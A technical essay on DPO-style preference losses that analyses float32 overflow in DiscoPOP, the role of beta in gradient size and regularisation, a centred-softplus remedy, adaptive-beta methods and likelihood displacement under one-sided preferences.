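If βΔ falls below about −88.7, e^(−βΔ) overflows to infinity in float32. At that threshold, with τ = 0.05, the weight σ(βΔ/τ) is σ(−1,774), which float32 rounds to zero, and zero times infinity is NaN. The true product is about e^(−1,685), which should also round to zero. The correct loss for the pair is therefore 88.7, all of it from the logistic component.

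The gradient is also NaN at the same point. By the product rule, it contains the slope of the weight times the exponential and the weight times the slope of the exponential, and both products evaluate to zero times infinity.

The overflow occurs at a fixed value of βΔ, so a larger β brings it closer in terms of Δ:

| β | Overflow in float32 or bfloat16, in Δ | Overflow in float16, in Δ | Change per token needed in float32 | Result on IMDb |
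|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1,774 | −222 | 2.6 million-fold | converged |
| 0.5 | −177 | −22 | 4.4-fold | converged |
| 1 | −88.7 | −11.1 | 2.1-fold | converged |
| 2.5 | −35.5 | −4.4 | 1.34-fold | NaN |
| 5 | −17.7 | −2.2 | 1.16-fold | NaN |

The fourth column assumes two responses of 60 tokens each. It gives the factor by which every chosen token would have to become less probable, and every rejected token more probable, for the pair to reach the float32 limit. At β = 0.05, the required change is too large to happen in practice. At β = 5, an average change of about 16 per cent per token is enough, because small changes add up over a whole response.

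It is less clear whether any pair went that far. For a rough comparison, the model card *gpt-imdb-cdpo_0.15-beta_0.1* describes the same IMDb-tuned GPT-2 after training with a conservative variant of DPO at β = 0.1. The average scaled margin was 1.39, so Δ averaged about 14, and the model ranked 7 per cent of the pairs wrongly. Margins of this size are therefore normal for the model, but these were mostly positive and β was much smaller. At β = 5, DiscoPOP's loss on a pair is below 0.01 by the time Δ reaches 1, so a stable run is unlikely to produce margins of 17 in either direction.

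A pair at −17.7 would mean something had already gone wrong, which agrees with the order of events. The IMDb runs used 64 pairs per update (two on each of four GPUs, accumulated over eight passes). One pair near the limit would add about 1.4 to the average loss of its update, compared with a loss of 0.85 at the start of training. Several such pairs would produce a sharp spike. As soon as one crossed the limit, the loss and the gradient would become NaN.

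Overflow thus explains the NaN but not the spike. Without the overflow, the runs might have recovered, since the loss has a slope of nearly β for a badly misranked pair, which pushes the pair back toward the correct order.

### The loss as GPT-4 wrote it

In GPT-4's original code, the weight is σ(Δ) instead of σ(βΔ/τ). When Δ is very negative, σ(Δ) is close to e^Δ, and the weighted exponential becomes approximately

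e^Δ · e^(−βΔ) = e^(−(β−1)Δ)

With β below 1 this shrinks as the ranking gets worse, because the weight falls faster than the exponential grows. With β above 1 the exponential wins and the loss truly explodes. For a pair at Δ = −10:

| β | Corrected loss | Loss as generated | Slope in Δ, as generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 3.3 million | −4.9 million |
| 5 | 50 | 2.4 × 10^17 | −9.4 × 10^17 |

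These gradients are enormous, and the change at β = 1 is consistent with the IMDb runs, which succeeded at β = 1 and failed at β = 2.5. If those runs had used GPT-4's version, Lu and colleagues would be right about a large gradient but wrong about its location. The gradient explodes far to the left of zero, and GPT-4's loss has no hump at these values of β.

### Which loss the failed runs used

Lu and colleagues say they used corrected code for IMDb. Their description of the loss curves supports this, because they write that DiscoPOP takes the form of DPO's loss when β is high. The corrected loss resembles DPO's apart from a narrow kink around zero, whereas GPT-4's version gives about 44 at β = 5 and Δ = −1, compared with 5 for DPO.

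The correction could have introduced a new mistake. Lu and colleagues say they based the corrected code on the formulas in their appendix, where the exponential has the wrong sign. Code that followed those formulas exactly would penalise large positive margins and hold pairs at slightly negative ones. But 92 per cent of the IMDb pairs they analysed ended up to the right of the hump, so the code used for that analysis cannot have contained the error.

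The height of the spike would show which version ran. In float32, the corrected loss becomes NaN if it exceeds about 88.7 on any pair, so a finite average over pairs cannot exceed that value. A recorded loss in the thousands would suggest that GPT-4's version ran. Lu and colleagues call the spike sharp but do not give its height.

The paper also doesn't give a number format for the GPT-2 runs or a gradient-clipping threshold, though it says the chat models were trained in bfloat16. The GPT-2 format matters only if it was float16, which would bring the overflow limit at β = 5 to a margin of −2.2. The public repository's introductory page names the script that launches the IMDb runs but lists neither setting.

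The card for the released chat model, Sakana AI's *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, still shows GPT-4's version of the loss. This is accurate for that model because it was trained at β = 0.05, where the two versions coincide. Anyone who copies the code and raises β above 1 will get the unstable version.

### Clipping comes after the damage

The training code for DiscoPOP builds on Hugging Face's libraries, whose *Trainer* clips gradients unless the user sets the threshold to 0. Unless the IMDb script changed this default, the failed runs were already using gradient clipping, the remedy that Lu and colleagues propose.

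Clipping could not have repaired the NaN in any case. It takes place after the program has computed the gradient and just before the optimiser uses it, whereas the overflow happens earlier, inside the loss. As PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.clip_grad* shows, the clipping function by default applies its usual rule even to a norm that is infinite or NaN:

| Gradient before clipping | Norm | Multiplier, with a threshold of 1 | Gradient after clipping |
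|---|---|---|---|
| All entries finite | 5 | 0.2 | a fifth of its length |
| All entries finite, but the norm overflows | infinity | 0 | all zeros |
| One entry infinite, the rest finite | infinity | 0 | NaN in that entry, zeros elsewhere |
| One entry NaN | NaN | NaN | NaN everywhere |

The second row is fairly harmless because the batch contributes nothing to the update. In the third row a single parameter receives a NaN, but this is usually enough to ruin the output because a language model combines its parameters in every prediction. The DiscoPOP overflow belongs in the last row. The slope of the loss is NaN and multiplies all of ∇Δ, so every entry of the gradient is NaN even before clipping.

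AdamW then writes the NaN into its two running averages as well as into the parameters. The averages stay NaN on later batches, even if the new gradients are finite, because each new average is computed partly from the old one. Restoring only the parameters would not fix the run, since the next update would use the NaN averages.

PyTorch has a setting that raises an error when the gradient norm is infinite or NaN. It is off by default in the 2.1 series, which the DiscoPOP code requires, but according to the documentation a future version will turn it on by default. With the setting on, the failed runs would have stopped at the first batch with such a norm, before the update damaged their parameters.

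Clipping might still have prevented the overflow indirectly. If one unusually large gradient moved the policy into the region of very negative margins, a lower threshold would have made that step smaller. The benefit is limited with AdamW because it already dampens sudden jumps.

### Why the loss dropped to 0

A loss of 0 normally means the model ranks every pair correctly by a wide margin. A model whose outputs are NaN cannot do that, so the zero probably comes from the logging code.

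von Platen (2021), in *[Trainer] Add nan/inf logging filter (#13619)*, wrote the filter that by default keeps non-finite losses out of the log of Hugging Face's trainer. In place of such a loss, the trainer substitutes the average loss of the current logging window, the group of steps that it combines into one entry. The documentation warns that this affects only the logged values and leaves the gradients as they are. (The line of code in the original commit lacks a pair of parentheses and does not compute that average, so the explanation here follows the documented behaviour.)

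Suppose the trainer logs every ten steps and the first NaN comes at step 47. The losses at steps 41 to 46, including the spike, are still finite. The filter replaces the losses at steps 47 to 50 with the average of those six, so the entry for step 50 is an ordinary, if high, number. From step 51 onwards, every loss is NaN. The total for the new window starts at zero, so the filter replaces each NaN with zero, and the entry for step 60 and all later entries are 0.

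This reproduces the sequence that Lu and colleagues observed. It also implies that the spike consisted of finite losses, because the filter would have hidden any infinite ones. Without the filter, the log would have looked different. A contributor to the forum thread *`nan` training loss but eval loss does improve over time* explains that a single NaN used to turn every later displayed loss into NaN, because the display averaged all the losses so far.

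A user in the discussion *nan or 0.0 loss when training with flash attention* also reported a loss of 0 with NaN gradients, while training an unrelated model. Another participant suggested that an outdated version of PyTorch could be responsible. We can therefore tell from the logged zero that something became non-finite, but not what. A library fault is unlikely to explain the DiscoPOP runs, since six runs with smaller β converged.

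### Repairs and what they cost

The cleanest repair is to rewrite the formula so that the large number never appears. Since w = σ(βΔ/τ), the weighted exponential equals

w · e^(−βΔ) = exp(log σ(βΔ/τ) − βΔ)

The program now adds the two exponents before exponentiating. At βΔ = −88.7 the sum is −1,774 + 88.7, or about −1,685, and its exponential correctly rounds to zero. For any margin, the sum is at most −0.2, so its exponential is at most 0.82 and cannot overflow. The loss is mathematically unchanged, and the only extra computation is one call to a log-sigmoid routine.

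DPO implementations use the same principle. The walkinglabs tutorial *dpo family* computes log σ(x) as −log(e^0 + e^(−x)) with a log-sum-exp function, which factors out the larger exponent before exponentiating.

Rewriting GPT-4's version would not prevent overflow at high β, because the true value of the loss is itself large. At β = 5, rewriting would only move the overflow point from Δ = −17.7 to about −22.

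Another option is to clamp the exponent, replacing −βΔ with a limit such as 80 whenever it exceeds that limit. The exponential then stays finite, so multiplying it by zero gives zero rather than NaN. But beyond the limit the clamped term is constant and contributes no gradient. In the corrected DiscoPOP loss, this is harmless if only the exponential component is clamped, because its true gradient is already negligible there. Clamping βΔ before it enters both components would also remove the logistic gradient, so the pairs that the policy ranks worst would no longer be corrected. A plain exponential loss has no second component, so clamping it always removes the gradient for those pairs.

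The trainer can also skip any update whose loss or gradient norm is not finite, but it must do so before AdamW updates its running averages. This works with any loss and catches overflows from other sources, but in the IMDb runs each skipped update would have discarded 64 pairs because of perhaps one. The skips also systematically exclude the batches that contain the worst-ranked pairs. Those pairs return in the next epoch and cause another skip unless the model's ranking of them has improved. A run with many such pairs could stop learning without anything unusual appearing in its log.

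Higher precision moves the limit but does not remove it. At β = 5, switching from float16 to float32 moves the limit from −2.2 to −17.7, and float64, which overflows at an exponent of about 710, moves it to −142. Switching from bfloat16 to float32 barely changes the limit. Using the wider format for only the margin and the loss adds little overhead, since each pair has just one margin. Running the whole network in float64 would add far more overhead and protect the loss no better.

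### An experiment that would decide

The most informative test would be to repeat the run at β = 5 with the same seed, data order and clipping threshold, changing only the weighted exponential to the rewritten form above. Apart from rounding, the new run would match the old one until the first overflow. If it then continued without a NaN, overflow in the exponential caused the failure. The new run might still show a spike, but that would have a separate cause, perhaps the sharp curvature near zero or too high a learning rate. Lu and colleagues report that an IMDb run took about 30 minutes on four GPUs, so the test would need little compute.

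The log should contain the smallest margin in each batch, the gradient norm before clipping and the unfiltered loss. If overflow caused the NaN, the original run's first NaN will come in a batch with a pair whose margin is below −17.7 (or below −2.2 in float16). Lu and colleagues' explanation requires the gradient norm to surge while the margins are still between the dip and the hump (−0.024 to +0.014 at β = 5). A DPO run at β = 5 would be a useful control, because DPO has neither the hump nor the exponential component. The published comparisons stop at β = 1 for every loss, so they don't show whether DPO would also have failed at β = 5.

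If the rewritten loss also ended in NaN, the next step would be to check the network itself. Hugging Face's *Debugging* describes an option that detects infinite and NaN values in a model's activations and weights. If the loss overflows first, the activations stay finite until the resulting update turns the weights to NaN. If the activations became non-finite before that update, the problem would be in the network's own computations.

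## A DPO sweep in which weaker regularisation stopped the learning

Ordinary DPO has no dip in which a pair can get stuck and no exponential term that can overflow, so the effect of β on training is easier to see. Kruzhilov trained one model with DPO at many values of β and a single learning rate. The policy moved furthest from the reference model at β ≈ 0.0025. Below that it moved less, and at β = 0.0005 it barely moved, although a weaker penalty should let it move further.

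### The sweep

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat model with four billion parameters, on about 36,000 human preference pairs from HelpSteer3. The training used LoRA, which updates small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It ran for six epochs using plain SGD with a learning rate of 2 × 10^(−4) and batches of 24 pairs. To estimate the KL divergence, Kruzhilov sampled eight responses to each of 256 validation prompts and averaged the log-ratio per token.

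Over five seeds, the final KL per token averaged 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. A KL of 0.83 means that a typical token is 2.3 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. In a denser sweep of 14 values, the KL peaked at 1.00 at β = 0.0025 and was only 0.010 at β = 0.3. The common default of β = 0.1 falls between two measured values, 0.075, where the KL was 0.066, and 0.2, where it was 0.019. At this learning rate, the default would have moved the policy about as little as β = 0.0005, which is 200 times smaller.

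Weaker regularisation stopped the learning because β also scales the DPO gradient, −βσ(−βΔ) · ∇Δ. A smaller β lets margins grow further, but it shrinks every update in proportion. At the start of this sweep, the average gradient per parameter was 4.1 × 10^(−6) at β = 0.0005 and 16.4 × 10^(−6) at β = 0.002.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also names two roles of β, but they are the coefficient on the KL penalty and the factor that turns margins into preference odds. Both concern the objective and its optimum, whereas Kruzhilov adds that β also acts as a learning rate in a run of fixed length. If people's choices are noisy, the β in the DPO loss equals the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the noise, and preference data alone cannot separate the two.

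### A model of where training stops

Kruzhilov turns this into a formula by supposing that a pair stops learning once the size of its slope falls below some tolerance τ. Since σ(−βΔ) = 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), the stopping condition is

β/(1 + e^(βΔ)) = τ

Solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The slope is largest at the start, where it is β/2. If β is below 2τ, the slope is below the tolerance from the first step, and the model never learns from the pair. As β increases beyond 2τ, Δ* rises to a peak of about 0.28/τ at β ≈ 4.6τ, then falls. The peak is where the derivative of Δ* with respect to β is zero. With v = β/τ − 1, this condition becomes log v = 1 + 1/v, which gives v ≈ 3.59.

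With τ = 0.0006, learning should be impossible below β = 0.0012 and the margin should peak at 464 when β is about 0.00275. At β = 0.01, the ratio β/τ is 16.7, the logarithm of 15.7 is 2.75, and Δ* is 275. The last column below works out the formula for other values:

| β | KL per token | Mean validation margin | Δ* for τ = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16 | no learning |
| 0.001 | 0.353 | 28 | no learning |
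| 0.0015 | 0.611 | 73 | 270 |
| 0.002 | 0.833 | 122 | 424 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 461 |
| 0.005 | 0.842 | 120 | 398 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.04 | 0.130 | 29 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12 | 21 |

From β = 0.0015 to 0.075, the measured mean stays between a quarter and about a third of Δ*, so the formula roughly matches the shape of the measured curve. Kruzhilov does not expect the heights to match, because Δ* is a ceiling for a single pair and the mean covers some 1,900 pairs with very different margins. Kruzhilov read τ off the peak, and a second estimate of τ, 0.00064, came from fitting the same curve, so the position of the peak is not a prediction.

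The model assumes that one τ holds for every β and throughout a run, although the learning rate decays, and it treats each pair as if it trained alone. It also assumes that the run lasts long enough to reach the ceiling. Kruzhilov's own measurements cast doubt on that. Under SGD, one step raises a pair's margin by roughly

α · g² · βσ(−βΔ)

where g is the length of ∇Δ. Kruzhilov estimates g at about 250 early in training, and the learning rates of all 9,078 steps add up to 0.91. With these numbers, a pair at β = 0.0025 would need about eight times the length of the actual run to reach Δ*. Using the larger g of about 365 that Kruzhilov reconstructs for later in training, it would still need about four times.

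The same rule gives a different picture of the smallest values of β. There the sigmoid stays near ½, so the total gain in margin is about ½βg² × 0.91. That comes to 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001, and the measured means were 16 and 28. The match is probably part luck, because g is an average over batches and grew during training. Still, it suggests that these runs were slow, not stuck, and that more steps or a higher learning rate would have moved them. (Kruzhilov does not make this comparison, and puts the movement below the threshold down to random variation between batches.)

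A limit on training time would by itself produce the rise and fall. Without the tolerance, running the rule for the available steps gives the largest margin at the β for which βΔ reaches exactly 2. With Kruzhilov's numbers, that β lies between 0.008 and 0.012, three to four times higher than the observed peak. The tolerance fits the peak, but it wrongly implies that no learning happens to the left of it, where the time limit does explain the curve. Under either explanation, the drop in KL at small β follows from the size of the updates, without any instability.

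### Why loss curves at different β cannot be compared

The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has separated the two responses twice as far.

Whole training runs can hide a difference in the same way. Kruzhilov paired runs so that the learning rate times β was equal. The run with the larger β leads at first, because its βΔ grows faster. Its gradients then fade sooner and the other run catches up. By the end, the validation losses were nearly equal while the policies were far apart:

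| Data and model | β | Final validation loss | Final KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.81 and 0.28 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.72 and 0.12 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.1 and 1.3 |

On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, the losses differed by up to 0.03 earlier in training. The first pair of runs, averaged over four seeds, had losses that overlapped almost throughout. Yet their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, were 48.6 per cent at β = 0.01 and 62.4 per cent at β = 0.02. Choosing between these two runs by loss would have been no better than chance. The better policy had moved less from the reference model.

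To compare different values of β, Kruzhilov evaluates the validation pairs with β fixed at 1 and the reference terms left out. The result tracks the margin, so it measures how strongly a policy separates the pairs, not text quality.

### When AdamW hides the effect, and when it returns

Under AdamW the factor β would cancel completely but for the small constant ε. If the gradient is βh, where h is everything except the factor β, the step becomes

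−α · m_h/(√v_h + ε/β)

with m_h and v_h the running averages for h. The step falls to half its normal size when β equals ε/√v_h, which Kruzhilov calls the critical β. Well above this value β has no effect on the step, and well below it the step shrinks in proportion to β, as with SGD. At nine times the critical value, the loss of speed is 10 per cent.

The critical value depends on the model, the data and the stage of training. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov estimates 6.5 × 10^(−7) at the start and 4.4 × 10^(−8) by the end. For the language model Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF, it fell from 1.1 × 10^(−5) to 1.8 × 10^(−9) because gradients grew more than a thousandfold once the policy began to move. A larger ε raises the critical value, and so does gradient clipping. Typical values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, are thousands of times too large for ε to matter, which is probably why the effect went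 unnoticed for so long. Under AdamW, a small β therefore usually removes the restraint on the policy without changing the speed of training, and in a later case this destroyed the model.

Kruzhilov did find the slowdown under AdamW at extreme settings. With Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, runs at β = 10^(−6) and below stayed close to the reference model, while a run at β = 0.001 learned clearly. The formula does not fully account for this, since at β = 10^(−6) it predicts steps about 60 per cent of the normal size at the start and nearly full size by the end. This may be partly because the formula uses a root-mean-square gradient, which a minority of large entries dominates. In the UltraFeedback logs the average entry was only about a quarter of the root-mean-square value, so most parameters would have moved more slowly than the formula predicts.

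### The centred-softplus loss

The remedy Kruzhilov proposes is to subtract log 2 from the DPO loss and divide by β:

(1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2)

This is the centred softplus, which other researchers had introduced for use inside neural networks. Shifting a loss and dividing it by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks policies, so the optimum stays the same. The slope becomes −σ(−βΔ), which is −½ at the start for every β. In the stopping model, the reachable margin becomes (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ), which grows steadily as β shrinks, with no peak or threshold. The two policies from the earlier example also get different losses, −38 for a margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and −19 for a margin of 50 at β = 0.02.

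As β approaches zero, the standard DPO loss approaches the constant log 2, while the centred version approaches the linear function −Δ/2. Training with the centred loss at β = 0 therefore pushes the two responses in every pair apart with the same force, however far apart they already are, and only the learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the policy moves. Kruzhilov tried this setting with AdamW on HelpSteer3 and found it less stable than any run with β above zero. He presents it as a limiting case and does not recommend it as a default.

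Most of the evidence for the new loss confirms the algebra. Under SGD, a centred run with learning rate βα should make the same updates as a standard run with learning rate α. On UltraFeedback, the centred runs scored 49.4 and 63.4 per cent at the two values of β, close to the 48.6 and 62.4 per cent of their standard counterparts. The centred runs' training losses did not coincide, ending at about −17.5 and −9.0. On HelpSteer3, across eight paired seeds, the length-controlled win rates were 54.7 per cent for standard DPO and 55.5 per cent for the centred loss, with no significant difference on any measure. Kruzhilov claims no gain over a DPO run with a well-tuned learning rate. With AdamW at ordinary β, the two losses should train almost identically, but the new one also gives an interpretable loss curve.

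The change takes a few lines of code, but the old settings no longer work as before. Under SGD at β = 0.01, keeping the old learning rate would make every update a hundred times larger. On HelpSteer3, the initial gradient norm would be around 125, compared with 0.3 for standard DPO at β = 0.0025, so a clipping threshold of 1 would clip gradients from the first step.

### A length-normalised loss that did best at β = 10

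Some preference losses work at values of β that would look absurd for DPO. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to interrupt group discussions with remarks that make people re-examine their assumptions. Their loss is a squared one,

(1 − β(Δ₁ + Δ₂))²

where the two margins come from the same pair of responses, once with and once without a written summary of the group's conflicting beliefs. They tried β = 10, 5, 1 and 0.01. The best was 10, and 0.01 failed to separate good remarks from bad ones. At 5 or lower, the implicit reward tended to rise at first, but the policy soon degraded and gave low probability to the preferred remarks.

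The result looks strange partly because Nath and colleagues divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, so their margins are averages per token. For a response of 20 tokens, β = 10 on the average is the same as β = 0.5 on the sum. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) shows a similar shift after tuning β for several losses, with four learning rates tried for each value. The best values ranged from 0.003 to 0.05 for DPO and from 0.5 to 2 for SimPO, which also averages over tokens and uses no reference model.

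The degradation at lower β fits the usual view of β as a restraint. The squared loss pulls the summed margin towards 1/β, which is 0.1 per token at β = 10, 1 at β = 1 and an unreachable 100 at β = 0.01. The failure at 0.01 is harder to interpret. Nath and colleagues judge separation partly by the reward margin, which contains β as a factor, so a policy at 0.01 would need a log-probability margin a thousand times larger to score the same as one at 10. Their loss values have the same problem. They also found lower accuracy at small β, which scaling cannot explain, but without a KL measurement it is unclear whether the policy at 0.01 stayed near the reference or moved away in an unhelpful direction.

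In *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), which trained models on mathematical reasoning, a larger β went with both larger updates at the start and more restraint afterwards. A SimPO run at β = 10 began with larger gradient updates than a run at β = 2 but collapsed later, with a slightly lower peak score. The run at β = 10 also had a lower learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of β.

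### DualLoop-DPO: adjusting β during training

If β does two jobs that matter at different times, one might change it as training proceeds. DualLoop-DPO, which Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, presented at the AAAI conference, does this with two feedback loops. The fast loop raises β on batches where the model is uncertain:

β_total = β_base · (1 + 4H)

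where H measures the entropy of the batch. The slow loop keeps a running average of the KL divergence and compares it with a target of 0.04. At each step it multiplies β_base by

exp(0.01 · (KL − 0.04)/0.04)

It starts β_base at 0.1, keeps it between 0.05 and 2, and leaves it unchanged when the KL is within 10 per cent of the target.

The abstract justifies this design by stating that a low β gives gradients too weak to learn from, while a high β amplifies updates and causes excessive drift from the reference. But the slow loop *raises* β when the KL is too high. If a high β caused drift, this would increase the drift, and the loop would then raise β further.

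The gradient formula shows how the claim and the controller can each be correct for part of a run. For a given margin Δ, the slope βσ(−βΔ) grows with β while βΔ is below about 1.28 and shrinks beyond that. At β = 0.1, the turning point is a margin of about 13. Raising β therefore speeds up learning on pairs whose margins have hardly moved and slows it on pairs whose margins have already grown large.

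The evidence on drift at the end of training favours the controller. In Kruzhilov's sweep, the KL fell with every increase in β above 0.0025, and DualLoop-DPO only permits values above that. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in online DPO, where a judge model compares fresh responses from the policy. At each run's highest rating, the KL was 0.061 for β = 0.1 and 0.887 for β = 0.002, although these are smoothed values, not direct measurements. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) provides less direct support. It reports that DPO made a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model hallucinate with confidence more often as β fell from 0.20 to 0.10 and 0.05. The abstract's account of drift would fit a much smaller β under SGD, or the first steps of a run. Chai's runs were short, at 120 steps, and without a record of the KL we can't tell whether the slow loop held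 it near the target.

Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 pairs from UltraFeedback, with one seed and a batch size of 4. Two judge models then compared responses to 200 prompts:

| DualLoop-DPO against | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The untrained model | 87.0% |
| DPO with fixed β = 0.2 | 86.3% |
| DPO with a β schedule | 86.0% |
| Beta-DPO, which adapts β to each batch | 77.6% |
| Epsilon-DPO, which adapts β by perturbing it | 77.5% |

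These win rates are hard to reconcile. In an earlier comparison on 50 prompts, the fixed-β model beat the untrained one 92 per cent of the time according to one judge and 84 per cent according to the other. If quality can be measured on a single scale and DualLoop-DPO beats the fixed-β model 86 per cent of the time, it should beat the untrained model about 98 per cent of the time, not 87. The judges also disagreed about the adaptive rivals. GPT-4o-mini preferred DualLoop-DPO to Beta-DPO in 91 per cent of cases, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 64 per cent. On safety prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset, every DPO variant lost to the untrained model, with DualLoop-DPO winning 30.5 per cent of comparisons.

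DualLoop-DPO may also have beaten fixed β simply because it used a higher β. Chai tried fixed values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the highest did best, so the optimum may lie above 0.2. If H runs from 0 to 1, the fast loop multiplies β by up to five, and DualLoop-DPO may have spent most of its training above 0.2. A fair comparison would use a fixed β equal to DualLoop-DPO's average. Removing the fast loop did lower the win rate from 86 to 80 per cent, but that removes the higher β as well as the adaptation. Removing the running average of the KL lowered it to 78 per cent.

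Chai calls the loops lightweight but does not report how much compute they use. The DPO step already computes the log-ratios of the training pairs, but estimating the true KL requires the policy to generate responses during training, and Chai does not specify which of the two the method tracks. The method also replaces one setting with eight. Chai tuned them on UltraFeedback, the source of both the training pairs and the main test, and has not tried them on a larger run.

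## DPO on one-sided preferences: a loss with no finite minimum

In Kruzhilov's sweep, β affected how far the margins grew in a run of fixed length. With unlimited training, β would no longer determine how large most of them became, because preference datasets usually record only one judgement per pair. One response therefore always wins, and the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin becomes.

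### Why no value of β sets a stopping point

Suppose that several people judge the same two responses and that a share p of them prefer the first. If Δ measures the margin in favour of the first response, the average DPO loss is

−p · log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βΔ)

Its slope is zero where σ(βΔ) = p, which gives

Δ = (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p))

For p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the optimal margin is 13.9, and the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by about a million. At β = 1, the margin is 1.4 and the factor is four, so a larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model.

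If everyone prefers the first response, only the term −log σ(βΔ) remains in the loss. It approaches zero as the margin Δ grows but never reaches it, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, at any β. In the limit, the rejected response has probability zero. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to the Bradley–Terry model, which can represent a preference with probability 1 only as an infinite difference in reward, which no finite KL penalty can outweigh.

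Real preferences are rarely certain, but small samples make them look certain. A pair labelled by a single judge is always one-sided, and if 80 per cent of people prefer one response, three independent judges will all choose it 51 per cent of the time.

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a policy with three possible responses, a, b and c, and three recorded preferences: a over b, b over c and a over c. After 18,000 steps of Adam, the DPO policy had put all its probability on response a at every regularisation strength they tried. They suggest that RLHF may suffer less because its reward model underfits in practice. Fitting such data exactly would require infinite rewards, but the underfitted model's rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy.

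Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, describe all the optimal policies for a simple case in which each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. A policy is optimal if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a nonzero probability, however small. An optimal policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on text that appears in no pair. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can limit how fast training approaches such a solution but cannot change which policies are optimal.

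The margin Δ can grow slowly under SGD, because each step raises it in proportion to σ(−βΔ), which is close to e^(−βΔ) once βΔ is large. Each further increase of 1/β in the margin then takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. AdamW reduces this slowdown, because its steps stay nearly the same size if the gradients of all pairs shrink together.

### How both responses can lose probability

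The bandit policy of Azar and colleagues has a separate score for each response. On a single pair, a DPO step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. The log-probability of the chosen response changes at a rate proportional to 1 − π(y_c) + π(y_r), which is always positive, so in such a policy a pair cannot make its own chosen response less probable.

A language model can, because its scores share parameters. At each position the network computes a vector h from the text so far, and a token's score is the inner product of h with a vector that belongs to the token. Consider a made-up model in which these vectors are single numbers: −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The chosen answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Never". The margin grows by −1 − (−2) = 1 for each unit of h, so training increases h. Suppose h rises by 2:

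| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −2 | 90% | 25% |
| Never (rejected) | −4 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | +2 | 5% | 75% |

The margin has risen by 2, and at β = 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598. But the model now usually answers "Yes", because the update moved h in the direction that separates "No" from "Never", and "Yes" lies further in that direction than "No" does.

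Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall of the chosen response *likelihood displacement* and found it in real models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each model first had an epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The table gives the chosen token's largest fall during DPO, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Among the tokens that gained |
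|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The largest drop, in the last row, is harmless because the probability went to another spelling of the same answer. The reversals of meaning came from pairs whose two answers meant nearly the same thing.

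Safety training often produces such pairs. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from a chat model, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Although the training aimed only to make the models refuse, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

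For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score. They sum the hidden vectors h over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. On subsets of 512 pairs, the chosen responses' log-probability fell more when the score was higher, and rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the fall. The theory treats the hidden vectors as free parameters, which they are not, but the score still predicted the fall in trained networks.

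### The 3D-Properties experiments

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation, based on the size of gradients. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, a degradation of training into only suppressing rejected responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the data.

Yan and colleagues' toy policy is a three-layer network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two appear in no pair. The chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 0.12. During DPO, the chosen responses at first gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the chosen responses declined too, and the two unseen responses gained. To make the effect visible, they deliberately trained for 500 epochs, reusing each pair far more often than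 language-model training does.

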